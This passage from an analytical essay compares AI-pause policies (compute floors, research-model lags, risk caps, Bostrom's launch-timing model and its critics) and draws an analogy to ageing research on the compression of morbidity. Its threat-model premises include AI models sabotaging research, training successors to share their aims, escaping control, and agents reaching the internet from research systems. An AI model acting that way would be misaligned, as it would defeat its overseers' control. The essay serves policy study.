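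Life under the plan would still change very quickly. AI would match top human experts in the mid-2030s and then stop advancing for several years. The economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 percent of Americans would have jobs. The plan therefore spreads out the most dangerous advances in AI but concentrates a huge amount of social change in a short time. Its writers see a 5 to 20 percent chance that something like it happens, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 percent even if it does.

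### Four ways to slow the leading companies

For nearer-term regulation, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options. Gan sets out the example figures and what a regulator would have to check:

| Option | Example | What the regulator must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves customers | No compute trains or improves models |
| Compute floors | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each share of compute is doing |
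| Lag on research models | AI research uses only models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use |
| Risk cap | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself, as judged by outside assessors |

Anthropic's 14-day rule is a much shorter version of the lag. A lag also delays when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims. The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap ideal in principle, but warns that it needs more preparation and may be hard to carry out competently.

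Compute floors would leave at most 5 percent of a company's compute for capability research. In Gan's model, companies normally use half their compute for this research, and the limit would lengthen development from 18 months to about 33. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped improving. The leader could therefore lose its position during a 15-month delay, though a rival would need more than a year to catch up if the leader kept improving.

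Gan works out when a government can keep a promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. In the example, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the risk limit allows without safety research, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. That would take about 17 months at the assumed rate of progress if a company put all its compute into safety research. The limit on delay allows 30 months in total, so the government can't stay within both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed. It would then have to accept either a longer delay or a higher monthly risk.

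Gan also constructs a plan that would let a government keep both promises if safety research is only slightly more productive than this minimum. The plan would reduce the risk from 75 percent to 8 percent, and customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. But nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the danger, so a government would have to make its promises without knowing whether it could keep them.

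The same uncertainty helps explain why people who favour slowing down want such different amounts of time. According to Gan, Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that slower progress could add a year or two for alignment, testing and the study of models' inner workings. Amodei thinks current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he's right, a year or two may be enough. Kokotajlo wants a decade because he expects hidden failures and repeated false starts.

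### Objections to slowing down

Many objections concern China. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an online discussion of the plan, participants disagreed about whether China would catch up, although neither side was confident. Kokotajlo thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing the United States would also slow China, though less so as the gap closed.

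Other critics fear that monitoring chips would lead to a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the direct effect would probably be to raise chip prices by a few percent, while the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. It acknowledges that enforcing a ban can expand government power in other ways, as when the American ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning. In the online discussion, a defender of the plan argues that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, because fewer companies would control advanced AI and the public would know less about how they trained it.

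Economic limits may be harder to agree on than limits on AI research. The plan would let the production of robots and computing grow no more than fourfold a year, and the United States could have 80 million robots in 2032. Companies would trade permits at about $200,000 per robot. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that permits would cost more than this and that economic growth would slow significantly. It calls the economic limits the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

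*Radical Optionality* argues that safer development doesn't have to be slower. It recommends avoiding heavy regulation for now, while governments gather information and build the ability to regulate competently later. In the response team example, this means shortening the response instead of lengthening the gaps. This approach can work well if the government prepares before the capabilities arrive, but it does little about a danger that nobody yet knows how to defend against.

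So far, companies have agreed to much less than the AI Futures Project wants. The White House Accord sets no limit on speed. Amodei rejects a general pause, and he recommends a lag of 60 to 90 days for the industry, compared with nine months in the AI Futures Project's example. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still worth recommending the right policy to people who probably wouldn't listen.

### Damage that builds up slowly

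A slower transition also gives existing AI more time to do damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe with one that builds up from smaller harms, such as cyber attacks, manipulation, mass surveillance and lost trust. Each harm may look manageable, but together they weaken the institutions people rely on to recover. Eventually a fairly modest shock could cause a collapse that a healthier society would have avoided.

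Sienicki and Sienicki describe another gradual route, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take back control. This could happen without any disaster, even while people were becoming richer.

Stretching the transition makes these dangers worse if society can't repair the damage as fast as AI causes it. Suppose AI does three units of damage to institutions each month and people repair two. After two years the unrepaired damage is 24 units, and after ten years it is 120. If people can repair three units a month, no damage builds up, however long the transition lasts. A slowdown may improve this balance by giving courts, schools and security teams time to adapt between changes. But a pause that covers only new models leaves the existing ones in use, and damage will keep building up if they cause it faster than people can repair it.

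## When is a period of delay worth most?

Delay is usually scarce. A company with a four-month lead can hold back for only four months before a rival overtakes it, and a government that has imposed one pause may not find support for a second. If only one year of delay is available, its value depends on whether it comes now, while the most dangerous systems are still some way off, or just before somebody uses one.

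### The value of another month

Further delay makes sense as long as another month lowers the chance of catastrophe enough to outweigh the harm of waiting. That harm includes the danger people face in the meantime, from existing AI and from everything else, and the month's delay in receiving the benefits of new AI.

Suppose that somebody will eventually launch a superintelligent system, and that launching it today would end humanity with probability P. Safety research lowers P at a rate r per year. Until the launch, something else, such as an engineered pandemic, could end humanity at a rate b per year, and a system that works as intended would remove that danger. If only humanity's survival counts, waiting pays as long as

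r × P > b × (1 − P)

The left side is how much risk a year of waiting removes. The right side is the chance that humanity perishes during that year even though a launch would have gone well. If P starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, and b is 0.1 percent a year, the first year of waiting removes about 5 percentage points of risk and adds about 0.05. The two sides become equal only after about 38 years, when P has fallen to 0.9 percent.

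An early attempt at this comparison, in *Differential technological development*, used the median answers from a survey at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Participants put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. If the other 14 points are spread evenly over the 85 years from 2015, safe AI that arrives ten years sooner avoids about 1.6 points of other risk. Speeding up AI would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI by more than 1.6 points, to above 6.6.

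### Saving the delay or using it now

In these examples, safety improves at a steady pace, so we can use them to work out how long to wait but not when. In practice, a month of safety research may achieve much more at one time than at another.

*Slowing AI* lists reasons to think a delay is worth more shortly before the critical systems go into use. Researchers will have more powerful models to help them and a clearer idea of what the dangerous system looks like. The safety field will probably be larger, and governments will be more attentive. A company can also pay the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a particular system safe, only once it has that system.

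There are good reasons to use the time early, too. The earlier a safety method is discovered, the more models it can protect. Institutions are also slow to adapt, and a hospital that needs two years to replace its computers gains little from a three-month pause just before a launch. A late pause may also never happen, because it would have to come when the commercial rewards are closest. Bostrom notes that it is currently unclear which company is ahead and that any lead amounts to a few months.

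Slowing AI early doesn't necessarily make it harder to slow later. *Slowing AI* argues that rules that slow AI today would mostly make similar rules more likely in the future. The exception is a company's lead, which it can use only once to slow down. A temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations, for example, would stop the leading laboratories while the others caught up, leaving the leaders less room to slow down later. Making compute more expensive would slow everybody by roughly the same amount and preserve the lead.

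### Deaths as a cost of waiting

In February 2026 Bostrom circulated a paper on when to launch superintelligence if only the people now alive count. From this perspective, which philosophers call person-affecting, human extinction is bad only because it kills the people who exist at the time. Bostrom also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

On this view, the main harm from delay is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. Bostrom expects a well-behaved superintelligence to be able to cure disease and restore old people to youthful health. He assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average. If everybody kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent a year, the average would be 1,400 years.

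The simplest version of the model allows only two choices, launching now or never. If launching kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97 percent. The 1,400 years account for most of that startling figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

The main model adds the option of waiting while safety research continues. Before the launch people die at a rate m₀ of 2.5 percent a year (one in 40), and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 0.07 percent. The risk of launching today is p₀, and safety research lowers it at a continuous rate r. The launch date that gives the longest average life is then

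t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or today, if the formula gives a negative number. It produces these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Risk at launch | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 20% | none | 50% |
| 5% | none | 20% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 8 months | 19% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3% | 3.9 years | 3% |
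| 90% | 1.3 years | 1% | 1.7 years | 1% |

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, launching at once gives an average of 700 more years of life. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, even though a fifth of the people now alive die before the launch. Waiting longer would lose more life than it saved. The best wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace, because the work is soon done if safety improves very fast, and waiting gains almost nothing if it hardly improves.

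If only humanity's survival mattered, it would be worth waiting 38 years in the same case, until the risk was below 1 percent. Under the person-affecting model, the best time to launch is after nine years, when the risk is still 19 percent. The difference comes from the death rate, which makes each year of waiting 25 times as harmful as an extinction risk of 0.1 percent.

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people would die in the first years of waiting. That rate would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population, because most people now alive are far from old age. With 0.8 percent in the formula, the nine-year wait becomes about 20 years. The right answer is between the two, since the death rate among people now alive will rise as they get older.

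The best launch date also differs from person to person. In the same case, someone with a 6 percent chance of dying each year would want the launch in about three years, and someone with a 1 percent chance would want it in about 17. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should set an earlier date.

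He also tests how other assumptions change the result. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and a discount of 3 percent a year raises it from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Aversion to gambling with one's life lengthens it again. Under each of these assumptions, the wait is still a few years in most cases and long only when the risk starts very high.

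### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom lets the pace of safety research vary. He divides the time before launch into the years until a company has a system it could launch, and a deliberate pause after that. He expects moderate safety progress in the first period, because researchers don't yet have that system. Once they have it, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. During the pause, he expects very fast progress for a few weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, then several years at the earlier moderate pace, and hardly any progress after that.

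To illustrate with invented rates, suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready. Researchers cut it at a rate of 90 percent a year for three months, to 11 percent, and then halve it over the next year, to just under 6 percent. After that it falls by only 10 percent a year. At that pace, launching is the best choice in the main model whenever the risk is below 19 percent, so the best pause is 15 months. A 15-month pause before the system existed, when the risk was falling by 10 percent a year, would have reduced it only from 20 percent to 17.5 percent. With these rates, a late pause is the better plan even if it has only a one-in-five chance of happening.

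Bostrom's results also favour a pause of some months or a few years once the system exists, under a wide range of assumptions. When the decision-maker can also change the length of the first period, it is often best to shorten it and reach the productive stage sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

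The length of the pause should also depend on what researchers learn during it. In another version of the model, the system's risk is unknown, with seven equally likely levels from 1 to 99 percent. A system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, safety work has cut the average risk from 50 percent to 40. Passing lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and failing raises it to about 64. Such tests barely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but they can identify very dangerous systems. The best policy is to launch soon after a run of passes and keep waiting after failures, which a fixed launch date doesn't allow. This works only if decision-makers are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

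The best length for a pause also depends on conditions outside the laboratory. If nearly finished systems spread biological weapons or help start a war, waiting becomes more dangerous and the pause should be shorter. A medical breakthrough would make waiting safer and allow a longer pause. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon drop by 90 percent, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face no more risk of dying than they now face in ten.

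Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that his models don't by themselves support any policy. A pause that comes too early may seem pointless afterwards, so people refuse the next one. If it exempts national security, it may push the work into military projects with less oversight. Development may move to less careful countries, or the pause may require a system of control that outlives its purpose. It may also never end, because people who dread a risky step can keep putting it off. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading company uses up its own lead, since it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Current leads are too short for such a pause to last the 15 months in the example.

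### Objections to counting only people now alive

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds the paper alarming, partly because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about future generations. He accepts that Bostrom states the paper's restriction openly, but thinks this lets Bostrom publish a case for haste and disown it when challenged. He also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to study this question first and the other later.

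Häggström also objects that the model counts people's well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. He suspects that few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Yet in some cases the paper recommends launching immediately at a 95 percent risk. In the main model, this happens when safety research achieves almost nothing, so waiting is useless. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a step, and he points out that the paper doesn't discuss consent.

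Bostrom answered similar criticisms in an online discussion. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but it may be part of a more plausible view, so working out its implications is useful. He had already written papers from the perspective that includes all future generations, and he had planned to cover it in the paper too until the text grew too long. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. On legitimacy, he expects the outcome to depend on processes that aren't morally ideal in any case. He conceded that people may well quote the paper carelessly.

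The first of these replies is reasonable, but it limits what the paper can show, because even a modest concern for future people changes the answer greatly. One participant in the discussion supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all later generations. In the case with a 50 percent starting risk that falls by 10 percent a year, accepting that sacrifice moves the launch from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

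Many people also want their children and grandchildren to outlive them. Bostrom replies that the young want their parents to live too, so these wishes roughly cancel. That may be true of relatives already alive, but the reply doesn't cover the grandchildren people hope to have.

Other critics question the benefits. The calculation assumes everybody would gain the 1,400 years, although the people who control a superintelligence might not share it. It treats death as the worst outcome, although an inescapable tyranny might be worse. It also treats a medical breakthrough without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely one is. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait but noted that such progress has been slow. All three objections favour waiting longer than the model recommends.

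### Promising both safety and speed

The timing of safety research also matters to a government that commits to limits on monthly risk and delay before knowing how productive that research will be. In Gan's example, the 18-month sprint with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, the government caps the hazard at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent for all three together, and allows any milestone to arrive up to 12 months late.

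Under Gan's plan, the laboratory stops making its models more capable for 12 months and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late, using an eighth of its compute, and gives the rest to safety research. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the example assumes. The chance of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity.

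Customers would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and they would get no service at all for the first 30 months. The percentage is small because compute doubles every six months in the model, so most of the five-year value comes in the later years, after full service has resumed. If the government were sure of the assumed productivity, a milder plan with 7.5 months of learning would lose customers only 4.1 percent and leave a risk of 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be worth a lot, even if it didn't improve the research itself.

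All these numbers rest on judgment. Gan cites estimates much lower than 75 percent, including 25 percent by 2100 from a group of forecasters and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause would lower the risk from 75 percent to 40, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. The ceiling also allows a high total risk, since a hazard that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

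### Where the year should go

Gan also works out what a month of delay is worth at each point on the path. If the laboratory resumes its old path after the pause, one more month lowers the cumulative hazard by about

m × A − w

Here A is the remaining future hazard, m is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w is the monthly hazard from the models already in use. At the start, A is 1.39, m is about 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month of delay lowers total hazard by about 0.117. As development continues, w rises and A shrinks. Just before month 16, a month of delay with ordinary safety research stops lowering total hazard, because the existing model is now dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

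This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause at the end. Part of the disagreement is about what the AI does during the pause. In Bostrom's model, the finished system harms nobody until its launch, so the only harms during the wait are deaths at the ordinary rate and whatever other dangers exist. In Gan's model, AI is in use throughout and can escape control on any day. A late pause is therefore much more attractive if the developer can study the system in secure isolation. That isolation is not guaranteed, since OpenAI's agents reached the live internet from its research systems in 2026.

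The two models also differ on how safety research improves. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause in which the compute normally used for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Fall in catastrophe risk, starting at once | Fall in risk, best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
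| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

In this example, waiting to start the pause is clearly better only in the last row, where stronger models make research more productive and much of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even there, starting the pause immediately loses only about three points.

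Pausing too late can be a serious mistake. If development continues at full speed, the hazard passes Gan's ceiling soon after month 13. A pause that begins in month 14 may still reduce the danger ahead, but the hazard will already have been above the ceiling for weeks. Later research can't reduce the risk people faced in those weeks, and a catastrophe during them would be irreversible.

A government that cares about the ceiling may therefore have to reject the start date with the lowest total risk. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table, a 12-month pause keeps the hazard under a looser ceiling of 0.15 a month only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it starts earlier, the research is less productive and too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive. If it starts later, the hazard has already exceeded the ceiling. No 12-month pause of this kind can meet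 the original, stricter ceiling, and a pause that started immediately would have to last almost three years. Under the example's usual assumptions, learning first can meet the stricter ceiling because the laboratory continues to do unusually heavy safety research after development resumes.

Delay can raise the risk if nobody learns anything from it. Gan calculates that if safety research were useless, the compute floors described earlier would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and a 21-month lag on research models would raise it by about 17, because both would keep the world at dangerous levels of capability for longer.

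A full pause at the start would still lower the risk by nearly 5 points under the same assumption. Waiting is fairly safe while the laboratory has only the first models, and it would have more compute afterwards, so it would pass through the dangerous levels faster. This result holds only if moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous. A useless pause that began after month 13 would raise the risk either way.

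A government would have to know how far AI development had progressed to time a late pause well. In Gan's example, AI capability rises through the upper half of its range in the last three months, and three quarters of the danger occurs in those months. An official who misjudged the date by a few months could order the pause after most of the danger had passed, or after the catastrophe had happened.

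## What does research on ageing teach about timing, and where does the comparison fail?

Since the 1970s, ageing researchers have argued about whether postponing an illness means people spend fewer years ill or only start the same number of bad years later. The question about delaying dangerous AI capabilities is much like this one, but nobody has decades of measurements for AI, as ageing researchers do for illness. They weren't writing about AI, so applying their work to it is an exercise and not a position they have taken.

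### Three predictions about longer lives

Fries (1980), in *Aging, Natural Death, and the Compression of Morbidity* (morbidity means illness or disability), made the hopeful prediction that people would spend fewer years ill if healthier habits postponed chronic illness by more than they postponed death. Someone who would have fallen ill at 65 and died at 80, for example, might fall ill at 73 and die at 83, with 10 years of illness instead of 15. Fries noted that the average length of life had risen from 47 to 73 years so far in the 20th century while the maximum hadn't increased, and he calculated that the average could reach about 85.

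*Compression of Morbidity 1980–2011* (Fries, Bruce and Chakravarty, 2011) shows how to calculate such a limit on average lifespan. In 1900, a newborn American could expect to live to 49, and a 65-year-old to 77. By 2007, the figures were 78 and 84. The gap narrowed mainly because fewer people died young. If the trends since 1900 continued, the two figures would meet in 2035 at 85.4. Based only on the trends since 1980, they would meet in 2083 at 89.8. Fries and his colleagues raised their estimate of the limit from 85 to 90, but they say the hypothesis doesn't need a fixed limit, as long as the age at which illness begins rises faster than the age at death.

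Gruenberg had already predicted the opposite in *The Failures of Success* (1977). From the late 1930s, new antibacterial drugs sharply reduced deaths from pneumonia, which had often killed people who already had an incurable disease. The drugs saved these patients but didn't cure the underlying disease, so the patients lived with it for longer. In a Swedish community of about 2,500 people, researchers found 24 people over 60 with senile dementia in 1947, and all of them had died by 1953. In 1957 there were 48 cases, and five of those people were still alive in 1967. Gruenberg concluded that the average duration of the dementia had at least doubled, though he considered the numbers too small for a detailed breakdown by age and sex.

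Manton (1982), in *Changing Concepts of Morbidity and Mortality in the Elderly Population*, took a position between Gruenberg's and Fries's, which he called dynamic equilibrium. Doctors can lengthen an illness by preventing its fatal complications, as Gruenberg described, but also by slowing the disease itself. In that case people have the disease for longer but in a milder form, as many people with treated high blood pressure do. Manton thought most recent gains in life expectancy had come this way. He also criticised Fries for not explaining how society would care for everyone who fell ill before the hoped-for compression arrived.

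### What happened to the years of illness

Fries and his colleagues tested the hypothesis on two groups of fairly privileged Americans. One group was 2,327 alumni of the University of Pennsylvania, whom they followed from an average age of 68. They compared alumni who smoked, were obese or didn't exercise with those who had none of these risk factors. The lowest-risk group became slightly disabled 8.3 years later than the highest-risk group and moderately disabled 5.8 years later, but lived only 3.6 to 3.9 years longer. Healthy habits were therefore associated with a longer life and a shorter period of disability.

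The second study compared 538 members of a running club with 423 other healthy people over 50. The runners took 19 years to reach a certain level of disability, and the others took seven. The runners also died about eight years later than the others, so their disability was postponed about four years more than their death. The runners were five years younger at the start and smoked less. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but people who take up running may also be healthier in ways nobody measured. Fries and his colleagues claim only a modest compression from this study.

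National figures gave them further support. Between 1982 and 2004, the share of Americans aged 65 and over with any disability fell from 26.5 to 19 percent, slightly faster than death rates fell. But most of the improvement was in mild disability and in the number of people living in institutions. The share with very severe disability fell only from 3.5 to 3.2 percent.

Studies that count diseases instead of disabilities are less encouraging. *Mortality and morbidity trends* (Crimmins and Beltrán-Sánchez, 2011) found that disease had become more common in the United States, while death rates were falling more slowly. *Lifespan and Healthspan* (Crimmins, 2015) concluded that there had been little compression so far, because most health problems were not starting at markedly later ages. A later review, *Trends in Morbidity, Healthy Life Expectancy, and the Compression of Morbidity* (Crimmins,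 Zhang and colleagues, 2021), again reported more years with disease and found that only some types of disability had declined.

Cutler, Ghosh and Landrum explain that researchers disagree partly because they have no single definition of morbidity. A diagnosis of diabetes can mean an abnormal blood test or a devastating illness. If doctors test more people, they find more diabetes and find it earlier, so people seem to spend more years ill even if nobody feels worse.

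The broadest recent estimate goes against Fries. Garmany and Terzic (2024), in *Global Healthspan-Lifespan Gaps Among 183 World Health Organization Member States*, subtracted healthy life expectancy from total life expectancy and found an average gap of 9.6 years. The gap was 8.5 years in 2000, according to Healio's *A universal challenge* (2024). It widened because life expectancy rose by 6.5 years between 2000 and 2019 while healthy life expectancy rose by only 5.4, according to Nutrition Insight's *WHO data reveals growing global inequities*. The United States had the widest gap, at 12.4 years, according to Scimex's *We are living longer*. Healthy life expectancy counts a year of illness as a fraction of a healthy year, depending on the illness's severity, so people spend more than 9.6 years with some illness.

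*Expansion or compression of long-term care in Germany between 2001 and 2009* describes relative compression, a weaker version of the hypothesis that Fries proposed later. In this version, people may spend more years ill as long as those years make up a smaller share of their lives. The world figures don't show this either, because the gap grew by 13 percent while life expectancy grew by only about 10 percent, from a level already well above 60 in 2000.

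According to a 2024 commentary in Medical Independent, Fries's insights were good but his predictions were inaccurate. That seems fair for the world as a whole, but his own studies suggest that some groups can shorten the period of disability, and he never claimed that compression was inevitable.

Researchers can test the question more directly in roundworms, because changing a single gene can make the worms live much longer. In 2016, Nicholas Stroustrup and his colleagues reported that many changes in diet, temperature and genes stretched or shrank the worms' whole pattern of deaths, like a clock running slower or faster. If frailty stretches in the same way, a worm that lives twice as long is also frail for twice as long. In 2015, Ankita Bansal and her colleagues found that several kinds of long-lived mutants spent a larger share of their lives frail. That same year, another team disputed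 this for one of the best-known mutants, after finding that it kept its top speed for longer than ordinary worms. As with people, the answer depends partly on how researchers measure health.

### The same subtraction for AI

Fries's reasoning also applies to the exposure window of a dangerous capability. The length of any period changes by the amount its end moves minus the amount its start moves:

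| Case | Start is later by | End is later by | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-risk alumni, compared with highest-risk | 8.3 years | 3.6–3.9 years | more than 4 years shorter |
| Runners, compared with non-runners | 12 years | 8 years | 4 years shorter |
| World, 2000 to 2019 | 5.4 years | 6.5 years | 1.1 years longer |
| AI example: onset delayed, defence slips less | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months shorter |
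| AI example: defence slips just as much | 12 months | 12 months | unchanged |

Healthy life grew by more than five years worldwide, but the period of poor health grew as well. Similarly, a government could announce that it had delayed a dangerous AI capability by a year without noticing that the defence against it had been delayed by 14 months. To know whether people are exposed for less time, it would have to measure both when the capability arrives and when the defence is ready.

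It would also have to use the same standard throughout. The dispute over diagnoses and disabilities has a close parallel in Project Glasswing, where the number of known software flaws grew largely because Mythos Preview was looking for them. Many of those flaws had existed for years, so a longer list didn't mean the software had become less safe. CISA's Jay Gazlay wants to concentrate on the flaws that let attackers do real damage, much as Fries wants to count the illnesses that stop people from living normally.

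Gruenberg's warning also applies here. Suppose a hospital protects an old computer system with a monitor that catches most attacks. The monitor makes the hospital safer this month, but the managers may also keep the old system for another five years because of it. If the monitor halves the monthly hazard and the system stays in use three times as long, the cumulative hazard rises by half. Manton's middle case would correspond to halving the monthly hazard and keeping the system twice as long, which leaves the cumulative hazard unchanged.

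### How much time a lower hazard buys

Ageing also offers a simple way to convert a lower hazard into time. In 1825, the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that the death rate among adults grows roughly exponentially with age. Gompertz's law is

m(t) = α × exp(β × t)

where m(t) is the death rate at age t, α sets its general level, and β is how fast it grows. Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Theory of Aging and Mortality*, fit the law to American men in the 2010s, with α at about 0.000058 and β at about 0.085 a year. On those figures, a man's chance of dying within a year is about 0.2 percent at 40, 1 percent at 60 and 5 percent at 80. The fit is good from about age 40. Farrell, Stubbings and colleagues (2020), in *The potential for complex computational models of aging*, call the law a useful approximation and say that nobody has settled whether it holds at extreme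 ages.

The death rate doubles every ln 2/β years, or about every eight. Halving it at every age therefore has the same effect as moving the whole curve eight years later:

½ × α × exp(β × t) = α × exp(β × (t − ln 2/β))

A man of 70 whose death rate has been halved is as likely to die this year as an ordinary man of 62. More generally, dividing the death rate by f postpones any given level of risk by (ln f)/β years. Manton mentions that Mormons, many of whom don't smoke, had death rates 30 percent below the national average. By this formula, they reached any given level of risk about four years later than average.

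The formula for filtered training data has the same form, with the compute multiplier k in place of f. In both cases, the time gained depends on how fast the danger grows:

| Hazard doubles every | Time gained by halving it | Time gained by cutting it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years (ageing) | 8 years | 27 years |
| 1 year | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 13 months |

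An adult's risk of death doubles about every eight years, so halving the death rate at every age would give people about eight more years of life. If the hazard from AI doubled every four months, a safety measure that halved it would delay its growth by only four months. The hazard would then be back at its original level, and developers would need to halve it again to keep it from rising further.

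Nobody has shown that the hazard from AI grows exponentially, let alone how quickly. Life tables record millions of deaths, but no AI catastrophe has happened from which to estimate a rate. Exponential growth in test scores doesn't show that the hazard grows the same way, because a model that can work twice as long without help isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. The hazard could also jump when a new model appears and fall when defenders catch up.

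If the hazard does grow quickly, though, it matters a great deal which months a delay removes. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 percent a month at onset and doubles every four months, and the defence is ready after 24 months. By then the hazard has reached 6.4 percent a month, and most of the danger has come near the end:

| Change | Cumulative hazard H | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.364 | 30.5% |
| Hazard halved throughout | 0.182 | 16.6% |
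| Defence ready four months sooner | 0.179 | 16.4% |
| Attackers kept out for the first four months only | 0.358 | 30.1% |

Finishing the defence four months early does as much good as halving the hazard for two years. The restriction in the last row keeps attackers out for four months, after which they have models as strong as they would have had anyway. It achieves almost nothing because it removes the four safest months. With a constant hazard, removing any four months would lower H by a sixth.

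The restriction would reduce the risk far more if it also delayed the growth of the hazard. If the whole process started four months later and the defence still arrived on its original date, the risk would be 16.4 percent, the same as with an early defence. Releasing a model late doesn't delay that growth if the developer continues to build stronger models in the meantime.

Under Gompertz's law, a treatment that lowers the death rate also differs from one that slows ageing. If a drug halves a man's death rate and he stops taking it at 70, he returns at once to the death rate of an ordinary 70-year-old and loses all eight years. If the drug had slowed his ageing instead, he would keep the benefit he had gained by then. Ending a pause is more like stopping the first drug when chips and methods have accumulated in the meantime, although in Gan's model the laboratory still keeps about five months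 of a 12-month delay.

Slowing a hazard's growth, however, takes time to have much effect. If the growth rate β were a tenth lower throughout life, a man's death rate would be nearly the same as usual in his youth and about half the usual rate at 80. In general, growth that is a tenth slower leaves the hazard at half what it would have been after ten of the original doubling times. This takes about 80 years for ageing, but only 40 months for a hazard that doubles every four months. The faster a hazard grows, the less valuable a single reduction is and the sooner slowing its growth helps.

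### Death ends an illness, and a defence ends a danger

The biggest difference between the two subjects is what ends the dangerous period. People want an incurable illness to last as long as possible because it ends when the patient dies, but they want an exposure window to end as early as possible because it ends when a defence is ready.

As a result, some of the numbers have opposite meanings for ageing and AI. Fries and his colleagues point out that a fatal heart attack at 50 involves very little illness, so by that measure it resembles the death of a healthy 95-year-old in her sleep. Nobody would call the early heart attack a successful compression of illness. For AI, however, ending the dangerous period sooner is usually the best way to shorten it.

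The start and end of the period are also linked in both cases. People who exercise and don't smoke fall ill later and die later. The later death is a benefit, even though it makes it harder to compress the period of illness. When delaying a dangerous capability also delays the defence against it, the link is purely harmful, because it cancels what the delay achieved.

The comparison with Gruenberg's failures is also imperfect. A patient with dementia who survives pneumonia is ill for longer but also lives longer, and the patient or the family may be grateful for the extra years. An extra year of exposure to an unpatched flaw gives people only what they save by not fixing it. The comparison is closer if the exposure comes from a model that people are using for good purposes, since they get another year of its benefits along with its dangers.

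Death limits how long an illness can last, but a defence against a dangerous AI capability may never arrive. If it doesn't, and the model's weights are public, the exposure window never closes.

Compression in Fries's sense can cause bunching. A person who postpones arthritis, heart disease and dementia to the last few years of life is more likely to get them at about the same time. Manton reports that American death certificates in 1969 listed an average of 2.7 conditions. Most people would still accept several illnesses in their final two years in exchange for ten more healthy ones. With AI, bunching can make the exposure windows longer. A policy that postponed every dangerous capability to the same year could therefore be worse than one that let them arrive earlier and one at a time.

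### Copies, attackers and rivals

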